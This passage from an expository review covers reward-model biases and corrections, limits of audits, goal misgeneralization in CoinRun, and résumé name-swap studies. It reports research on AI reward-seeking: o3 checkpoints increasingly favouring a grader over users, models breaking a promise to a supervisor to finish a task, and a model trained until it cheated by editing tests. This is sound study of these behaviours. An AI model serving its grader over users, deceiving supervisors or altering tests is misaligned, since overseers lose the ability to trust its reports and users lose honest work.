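The policy was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. The reward model was the Skywork model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. For each training prompt, the policy wrote four responses of up to 256 tokens. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward was

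R(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, and tested them on two sets of questions. MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions. TriviaQA asks for facts without offering any options, and here the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
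|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy within groups of answers given with similar confidence. Training without the penalty barely changed any of the TriviaQA figures, so the penalty caused the decline.

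Lost accuracy accounts for most of the increase in what Lamparth and colleagues describe as overconfidence. The policy overstated its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the additional 19 points, 15 came from wrong answers and 4 from higher stated confidence. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, which is too wide to come from the 1,000 test questions alone, so the four seeds must have given quite different results. At λ = 4, the interval still includes the 56% that the policy scored without a penalty.

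The larger penalty also did much more than cancel a bias. Training without it lengthened responses by only 6%, and a λ of about 3 would have kept them at their original length, but λ = 8 made them 11% shorter than before training. A developer could still easily make this mistake, because it doesn't show up in the response lengths or the MMLU scores.

Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty removes hedging, which adds words and already lowers reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues had measured the effect on scores with edited pairs that differed only in whether the answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models they tested, including this one, scored wrong answers significantly higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. At λ = 8, the length penalty on the hedge's seven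 words would lower the policy's reward by roughly another 0.7 points.

This could explain why stated confidence rose, but deleting a hedge does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They also did not count refusals, though they think an increase is unlikely. They cite an experiment by Yuchun Miao and colleagues (2025) in which the same kind of penalty made other models refuse too cautiously, so the side effect of a length penalty may be hard to predict.

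### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

The idealised form of reinforcement learning from the first section shows how such side effects can arise. In Lamparth and colleagues' notation, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the original policy. Here a small β means hard training, the reverse of the first section's notation.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, β is 1, and the original policy usually hedges in long responses.

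| Answer | Before training | Trained on both bonuses | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Long and confident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Short and confident | 40% | 36% | 58% |

Removing the length bonus reduces the share of long answers from 61% to 36%, as intended. It also raises the share of confident answers from 61% to 73%, although the confidence bonus is unchanged. Most long answers were hedged, so the length bonus had partly offset the confidence bonus. If length and confidence had been independent in the original policy, 73% of answers would have been confident with or without the length bonus.

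There is a simple formula if the features follow a normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … of them. Training then shifts the features' averages by Σc/β, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the features in the original policy's responses. Removing feature 1 from the score therefore changes the average of feature j by

−Σ₁ⱼ c₁/β.

The side effect depends on the weight of the removed feature and on its covariance with feature j, but not on the weight of feature j.

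### Reliance on a feature depends on the texts

A real reward model has no visible length bonus to delete, so an investigator has to estimate how much to subtract. Lamparth and colleagues define the linear reliance of a score R on a list of features Φ as

g(R; μ) = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where both averages are over the audit distribution μ, the prompts and responses used for the check. If the list includes a constant, these are ordinary regression coefficients. The standard correction for feature i is

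Mᵢ(R) = R − gᵢφᵢ.

On μ, the corrected score has zero reliance on feature i and the same reliance as before on the other features, so an investigator who checks the correction on the texts used to fit it will always find that it worked.

The correction may not work on texts unlike those it was fitted to. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words up to 200 words and nothing for any further words. Its reliance on length is one point per 100 words among answers shorter than 200 words and zero among longer ones. If an investigator fits the correction to short answers, it will subtract four points from a 400-word answer that gained only two from its length.

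In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the learned score included the square of one feature. The score's estimated reliance on that feature was +1.0 on one set of audit texts and −1.4 on another, where the feature's average was 1.5 standard deviations lower. With the same reward model and original policy, the correction fitted to the first set lowered the trained policy's true reward by 0.10, and the correction fitted to the second set raised it by 0.14.

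### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy π, trained on the original score, with a policy π′, trained on the corrected score. ΔJ is the change in average true reward from π to π′, and Δⱼ is the change in the average of feature j. They call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known.

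| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that tests on the audit distribution cannot distinguish these outcomes. Let B be any measurement that depends only on the joint distribution of R, Mᵢ(R), the true reward R* and Φ on μ, so B can use the true reward of every audited text. For every β > 0, there are four original policies for which every such B takes the same value, but training on the corrected score leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection respectively.

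The proof uses three features, which we can call length (φ₁), confidence (φ₂) and quality (φ₃). The true reward is φ₃ and the learned score is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. On the audit texts the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so correcting the score for length leaves φ₂ + φ₃. Under the four original policies the features are normally distributed, again with mean 0 and variance 1, but length has correlation ρ₁₂ with confidence and ρ₁₃ with quality. By the formula above, removing length from the score changes average confidence by −ρ₁₂/β and average quality by −ρ₁₃/β.

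| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| ½ | −½ | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Contaminated success |
| ½ | small δ > 0 | −1/(2β) | −δ/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same audit texts and scores, so no measurement B can distinguish the rows. (The full proof also restricts the features to a bounded range, for technical reasons.) Confidence falls in the second and third rows because the definition counts any change in a spurious feature, even a welcome one. Confidence would rise if ρ₁₂ were −½, and the argument would still hold.

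The result covers scores on a fixed set of sampled responses and also edited pairs, in which Lamparth and colleagues explicitly include benchmarks of style-controlled pairs and the rewrites that Wang and colleagues used. The scoring functions are identical in all four rows, so a given edit to a given text changes the score by the same amount in each row. An investigator could know the exact effect of every feature on the score and still not know whether the correction will help, because that depends on which features occur together in the policy's own responses.

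Samples from the original policy do contain this information, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not hold if the audit uses such samples and β is known. The investigator can then weight each response by exp(R/β) or exp(Mᵢ(R)/β) to estimate what training on either score would produce. In the invented example, a few hundred of the policy's answers, marked for length and confidence, would be enough to predict the rise in confident answers from 61% to 73%. The method is unreliable when training favours responses that the original policy almost never generates, since the sample will contain few or none of them.

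Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by a positive constant k leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing β by k. A correction that halves the spread of the scores therefore weakens training as much as doubling β would. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after any correction.

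A second theorem, which follows directly from the definitions, gives a sufficient condition. ΔJ and the Δⱼ identify the outcome if an investigator also knows the joint distribution of R, Mᵢ(R), R* and Φ under both trained policies, and knows which features are spurious. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short training run from at least two original policies, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and it can't rule out changes in unmeasured features.

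### Two published corrections on five reward models

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model by editing its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the score. To find the direction that represents length, they take verbose and concise versions of correct solutions and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector p. They then replace the activations h of every response with

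h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever lies along p. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between verbose and concise solutions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. Similar edits reduced the dislike of hedging and a preference for certain answer positions. Sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models were harder to remove, apparently because no single direction represents them.

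Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-n selection to test both this method and Huang and colleagues' smooth length correction from the section on sampled answers. The table shows results on AlpacaEval prompts. The correlations are between length and score among answers to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers selected after correction with those selected before it.

| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected / Fein / Huang | Win rate: Fein / Huang |
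|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.005 / 0.048 | 54.4% / 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 / −0.011 / −0.099 | 46.2% / 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 / 0.087 / −0.065 | 51.5% / 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 / 0.032 / −0.138 | 51.7% / 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 / 0.041 / −0.228 | 51.8% / 51.2% |

Fein and colleagues' correction moved every correlation towards zero and improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. It nearly eliminated the AllenAI model's correlation, yet produced the worst win rate in the table. Huang's correction reversed the smallest Skywork model's correlation and made it much stronger, but the selected answers still improved slightly. So even a correlation measured within each prompt poorly predicts the quality of the answers a reward model will select.

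On GSM8K's math problems, Fein and colleagues' correction raised the accuracy of the answers selected by the DeBERTa model from 32.8% to 36.4%. It changed the other models' results by at most 0.2 points.

### Learning corrections from natural and edited pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use both kinds of evidence to build a correction. They train a small network on a reward model's activations, with one output for each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They use natural pairs of responses to train each output to track its attribute. For most attributes, they then use rewrites that strengthen or weaken the attribute to establish which direction means more of it. Another output absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, such as the polish that Reber and colleagues cancelled by rewriting twice.

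The method edits only the last step of the reward model, in which the score is w·h plus a constant. If C is the covariance between the activations and an attribute's output across natural responses, the edited weights are

w − λ (w·C / C·C) C.

At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with that output on the data used for fitting. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than two points. For a new dataset, they combine edits for up to four attributes that strongly influence the scores on that dataset. The table gives the average gain in accuracy for five reward models, in percentage points, including when one source of training signal is missing.

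| Training signals | RM-Bench (hard pairs) | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| No natural differences | 7.1 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| No rewrites | 6.6 | 14.7 | 5.8 |
| No output for rewriting artefacts | 6.7 | 15.3 | 6.1 |

On average, natural pairs and rewrites both contribute, but two of the five reward models did better on all or most of the benchmarks without the output for artefacts. The gains on the first two benchmarks are also hard to interpret. The correct response there is always the shorter or plainer one, so a reward model that simply preferred such responses would get a perfect score.

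Liu and colleagues therefore also trained two small policies with GRPO, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model before and after editing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses to 100 held-out prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
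| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward kept responses close to their original length with no loss of quality. Best-of-n selection gave similar results. With 256 responses by Qwen3-4B to select from, editing the reward model shortened the selected answers from 265 words to 228 and hardly changed their quality (4.96 before and 4.97 after).

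This is better evidence than a benchmark score, though with 100 prompts the fall in sycophancy for Qwen3-4B amounts to only four responses. Liu and colleagues also asked the judge about unsupported confidence, which is close to what rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, but reported no results for it. The quality rating took calibration into account, so a large increase in overconfidence would probably have lowered it, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

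### Whether benchmarks predict the trained policy

Few researchers test their corrections on a trained policy as thoroughly as this. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting, counting the new tests of Fein's and Huang's corrections. Another 12 improved the results of an optimised policy, but their developers did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious features. For the remaining 13, no one measured how the policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 studies measured confidence in an optimised policy's responses.

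Lamparth and colleagues conclude that no method has enough evidence to certify success. Their standard is demanding because it requires listing spurious features and measuring each one. But 13 of the methods have no measurement of the policy's true reward, so they would fail a much weaker standard too.

Developers could skip these tests if benchmark scores reliably predicted the results of training. In what Lamparth and colleagues consider the most systematic study of this, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. They then scored each policy with the other reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, the more accurate of two randomly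 chosen reward models would give the better policy about 78% of the time with best-of-n selection and 72% of the time with reinforcement learning.

Those figures probably overstate how well the benchmark can distinguish between good reward models, because the added noise made the ten models differ widely in quality. Models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different policies. In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues (2024), the reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the worst of four policies, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The four policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run, so this ordering may be due to chance.

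Newer benchmarks address parts of the problem. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive length or formatting, and it compares its scores with the results of policies trained on four reward models. RewardBench 2 found that a reward model with a high score may still perform poorly in reinforcement learning when the policy comes from a different base model. This fits the theorem, in which the same correction succeeds or fails depending on the original policy.

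None of these studies compares how well edited pairs and sampled responses predict the results of training. In theory, samples from the policy that a developer is about to train should predict them better, at least when training keeps the policy near its starting point. The predictions that Shapira and colleagues made about sycophancy from average scores support this. A direct test would be to score the same reward models on style-controlled pairs and on samples from one policy, train that policy against each model, and check which scores better predict the results.

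## Goals that coincide in training: a game agent and a language model

We cannot separate the effects of two features using sampled texts in which they always occur together, and the same problem arises with an agent's goals. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the agent met in training, we cannot tell from any record of its training which one it learned.

### A coin that never moved

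*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with levels they weren't trained on. The agent starts at the far left, avoids deadly obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. An agent that pursues the coin and one that runs to the end will behave alike in all these levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later rerun in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. It picked up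 coins that lay in its way and ran past the others.

Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with one that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often, so seeing the coin may have influenced its behavior somewhat.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. More variety was needed when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

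### Why more levels do not help

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that the agent is equally likely to be pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Each recorded level multiplies the odds by

P(observed play | goal is the coin) / P(observed play | goal is the end).

In the original levels, where there is no overlap, this ratio is always 1, so the odds are still even after ten million levels. If the coin lay elsewhere in 2% of levels, a sample of 100 would include at least one such level 87% of the time, and the investigator would learn more from a larger sample.

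The reward does not distinguish the two goals during training either, because the agent earns it equally often by pursuing one or the other. Which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitute goals that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

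Moving the coin makes the likelihood ratio informative. Suppose an agent that pursues the coin would get it in 95% of edited levels, and an agent that ignores it would get it in 55%. Each coin collected then multiplies the odds that an agent pursues the coin by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and each coin missed multiplies them by 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. An agent that collects the coin in 59 of 100 edited levels is therefore almost certainly ignoring it.

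### What the agent wanted before the coin moved

The agent's behaviour in the new levels may not show that it had wanted to reach the end all along. Perhaps there was no fact about whether it wanted the coin or the end of the level during training. Nothing in training required it to distinguish the two, so it may have had a single undivided goal, or only a set of habits that worked.

Moving a coin does not change the agent's network, so the network's response to the edited level was already fixed before the edit. This answers part of the objection, in the sense that the edit reveals a disposition the agent already had, much as dropping a glass reveals that it was fragile. It is harder to show that this disposition amounts to a preference for one particular goal.

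Langosco and colleagues point out that other goals would also explain the behaviour, such as reaching the tall wall at the end. When they made the wall permeable to test this, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was not trying to reach the wall. However, the agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One part of the system therefore favoured moving right while another favoured the wall, so it is doubtful that the agent as a whole had one goal.

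In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This result helps predict what the agent will do in similar mazes, but it is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing yellow things rather than lines during training.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal. It compares how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed rule from observations to actions. On a small grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 7% for a policy that wandered at random after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Even where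 it works, it describes behaviour in the new situation, so it cannot settle what goal the agent was pursuing in the old one.

The objection therefore weakens claims about what the agent wanted in training more than it weakens predictions of what the agent will do. "It wants to reach the end" is a useful summary if it predicts the agent's behaviour under many edits. Each new edit can rule out some of the alternatives.

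### Edited games as a test of explanations

An edit can also test an explanation inferred from watching an agent play. Researchers often base such explanations on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used these maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had more direct experimental support.

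Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of their own by editing the state of Atari games. They changed the state rather than the pixels so that the game would draw the new screen. Blurring or masking part of an image can produce a screen that the game could never show. Some state edits, such as moving the player's character to a new position, can still make off-target changes. Atrey and colleagues call these "fat-hand" interventions.

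In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and many people believe that agents learn to aim at a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks. The saliency map strongly highlighted the tunnel, which seemed to support this. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence. They didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so the result discredits the map as evidence of aiming more than it shows that the agent doesn't aim.

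In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map often highlighted the displayed score. The score normally rises during play, so an agent could use it to track its progress. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score, counted it down, or reset it at irregular intervals. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the highlighting barely changed. So the score mattered to the agent, but the map gave little indication of how.

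Their third test shows that an estimate from edited games can also be too imprecise to settle a question. They asked whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they come closer. In ordinary play, this was true of one of the five enemies, with a correlation of −0.28 between distance and salience. When they edited the game to move the enemies, they found no significant effect and concluded that any causal dependence was very weak. For that enemy, however, salience changed by an estimated −0.011 per unit of distance in the edited games and −0.008 in ordinary play. The edited estimate was too uncertain (p = 0.75) to rule out an effect as large as the one in ordinary play.

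### Separating the grader from the user

As in CoinRun, a language model's behavior in training may not show which goal it has learned. The grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, usually rewards what users and developers want. When it does, a model that tries to satisfy the grader will behave like one that tries to help. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

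The remedy that worked in CoinRun may fail for a language model. In CoinRun the reward moved with the coin, so a few levels with the coin in an unusual place taught the agent to follow the coin. A language model's reward in training always comes from the grader. If the grader's scores on a task differ from what the developers want, training pushes the model towards what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore edited what models believed about the grader. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe a fictional state of affairs. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. They trained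 one copy of a model on each set, about 9,200 documents per copy, and gave both copies coding tasks that mentioned neither preference. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.

A positive gap means the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users'. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log odds instead of rates, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

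Both parties' preferences have to change together. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues gave models documents about only one party. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. It was still serving the leadership, but its behaviour suggested it was serving the law. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that a model might write comprehensions simply because reading about them brings them to mind. With the opposed preferences, both copies read about comprehensions and loops equally often.

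### The rise during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the released o3. The documents covered three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Covering these combinations required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint, which then wrote code for 14 kinds of task.

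On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, with a probability of practically 100% in each case. The three pairings without the grader served as controls. The gaps in those pairings changed comparatively little, whereas they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any party in the documents. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, however, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

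A second experiment tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a tool that it could unlock only by promising a supervisor never to use it. Some copies had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had read the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
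|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did after reading those that favoured finishing. Those documents therefore did not teach it to deceive, while the other set mostly stopped it from deceiving. At the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make honesty more salient whichever party favours it. If this off-target change is equally large in both copies, comparing them with each other instead of with the original removes it. Rewriting an answer twice relies on the same logic.

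The researchers checked the method on models whose goals they knew. They trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party the model had been trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than before that training. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

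The increase might instead arise because the late checkpoint thinks of the documents more often, and it did mention them more in its written reasoning. The increase remained when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of ten tasks. It is also debatable whether to control for this difference. Both checkpoints recalled the documents well when asked directly. Nearly all the spontaneous mentions concerned the grader, and a model that thinks about its grader more often may be more reward-seeking for that reason.

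### Stating a preference in the prompt

It would take much less work to tell the model in the prompt what the grader and the users want. Højmark and colleagues tried this, and both the early and the late checkpoint shifted towards the grader. But the grader's advantage over the other parties did not consistently grow with training. With the preferences in the user's message, its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69 points, while its advantage over the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

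They think this happens because a capable model can recognise a stated conflict as a test and try to work out what the tester wants. In some transcripts, models reasoned this way and chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its gaps whatever its goals.

Rejecting the prompts because they fail to show the expected rise is somewhat circular, since the study set out to establish that rise. A better reason to reject them is that their results are unstable. For GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, the grader's advantages were 19 and 40 points with the preferences in the user's message. Adding a one-line prefix that hinted at a hidden task changed them to −9 and −5.

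Implanting a belief by training on documents avoids stating it in the prompt, where the model might distrust it. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 transcripts for doubts about the implanted beliefs and found one clear case. The search could detect only doubts that the models stated, and more capable models may learn to recognise implanted beliefs.

### Whether training on documents creates the preference

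Moving a coin does not change the agent, but training on documents produces a new model, so Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the training changes only the intended beliefs. They took care that the documents described what each party wanted and never how AI models behave, so that a model could not imitate an example.

Their own checks suggest that the assumption is only roughly true. Before reading any documents, the models trained to please one party sided with it in 67 to 72% of test scenarios. Afterwards they did so in only 37 to 46%, although the scenarios had nothing to do with the preferences in the documents. They still favoured the party they were trained to please about three times as often as either of the others. The documents had weakened the preference the method was supposed to measure, but had not replaced it.

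The rise across checkpoints is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gap, which may partly reflect how the documents describe the grader. All four checkpoints read the same documents, so a flaw that affects them equally cannot produce a rise. But reinforcement learning could make a model more willing to believe that graders care about quotation marks without making it more willing to believe that executives do, so Højmark and colleagues go too far in saying that differences between the documents cannot explain changes between checkpoints. They found no sign of such a shift when they asked the checkpoints to rate the documents' realism, though they regard these ratings as weak evidence.

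The objection about CoinRun applies here too. The early checkpoint may have had no settled preference between graders and users, and the late one may have learned only a tendency to side with graders when the two conflict. Such a tendency still matters to a developer, since the conflict can arise in use. But the evidence that it grows with training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues also did not broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated prompts, which would show how much else the documents had changed.

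## Changing the name on a résumé

Training a model on thousands of documents may change much more than the intended belief. Replacing the name at the top of a résumé is a tiny edit that looks far cleaner. Social scientists used it to study employers long before anyone tried it on language models, and they still disagree about what it changes.

### Fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 made-up résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they gave one résumé, chosen at random, a name common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker, and the other a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The table shows how often employers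 called or emailed to offer an interview.

| Résumés | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% |

Résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. A stronger résumé clearly helped applicants with White names, but the gain for those with Black names was too small to distinguish from chance.

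Comparing real applicants could not have shown this. Employers know more about applicants than researchers do, so a gap between seemingly similar people might come from something only the employer saw. Earlier experimenters had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two actors never match exactly, and these actors knew what the study was about. Assigning names to résumés at random avoids both problems.

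Each employer in this experiment saw four different résumés, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. The résumés were therefore not quite edited pairs, and randomisation made the two groups equal only on average. A language model keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so an investigator can show it the same résumé under every name.

### How unequal variance can imitate discrimination

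James Heckman and Peter Siegelman (1993) objected that such experiments can mislead even when the applicants are identical on paper, because employers also care about qualities that aren't on the résumé and may believe that these vary more in one group than in the other. Heckman repeated the objection in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), saying that the experiments can show discrimination where there is none and can also hide real discrimination.

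Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), sets out the argument with a simple model of hiring:

P(callback) = Φ( (βX + γ − c) / σ ).

Here X is the quality of the résumé, β is its weight, and c is the standard an applicant must reach. The penalty γ is zero for White applicants and negative for Black applicants if employers discriminate against them. σ is the spread of the unlisted qualities, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

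Suppose there is no discrimination, so γ is zero for everyone, and every résumé is one unit below the standard. If σ is 1 for White applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants, the callback rates are 15.9% and 10.6%. White applicants get 50% more callbacks, as in the experiment, because more of them are likely to have unlisted strengths that make up for a weak résumé. If the résumés are instead one unit above the standard, the rates are 84.1% and 89.4%, and the employers seem to favour Black applicants.

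Neumark's reply uses the differences in quality between the résumés. In this model, an improvement in X has less effect on callbacks in the group with the larger σ. If employers give a qualification the same weight β in both groups, comparing its effects in the two groups reveals the ratio of their σs, which makes it possible to estimate γ.

Better qualifications helped Black applicants less, so the method implies that their spread was an estimated 15 to 37% larger. A larger spread is an advantage in a study with few callbacks, so the original comparison would understate the discrimination. Neumark estimates the part due to γ at 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 in an ordinary analysis of the same data. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference in spread is not statistically significant.

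The reply also depends on the assumption about β. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see a Black name. Those applicants' qualifications would then count for less, even if employers had no beliefs about spread. Neumark tests the assumption by checking whether the effects of different qualifications shrink in the same proportion, and the data are consistent with this. But the effects would also shrink in the same proportion if employers stopped reading, so the test can't rule out that explanation.

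Neumark regards a gap that comes only from unequal spread as an artefact of the experiment, because it depends on the quality of the résumés the experimenter chooses, and real applicants vary much more in quality. The same caution applies to tests of language models. If a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone in a test set, changing the names can hardly affect its decisions, so it will look fair even if names would affect its decisions about borderline candidates.

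### What a name conveys

Employers may infer more than race from a name, including social class. To test whether class explained their results, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find what share of the mothers who chose each first name had finished high school, then compared that share with the name's callback rate. If class were the explanation, names chosen by more educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, the correlation was negative, though never statistically significant. With at most nine names per group, the test could have missed a real effect of class.

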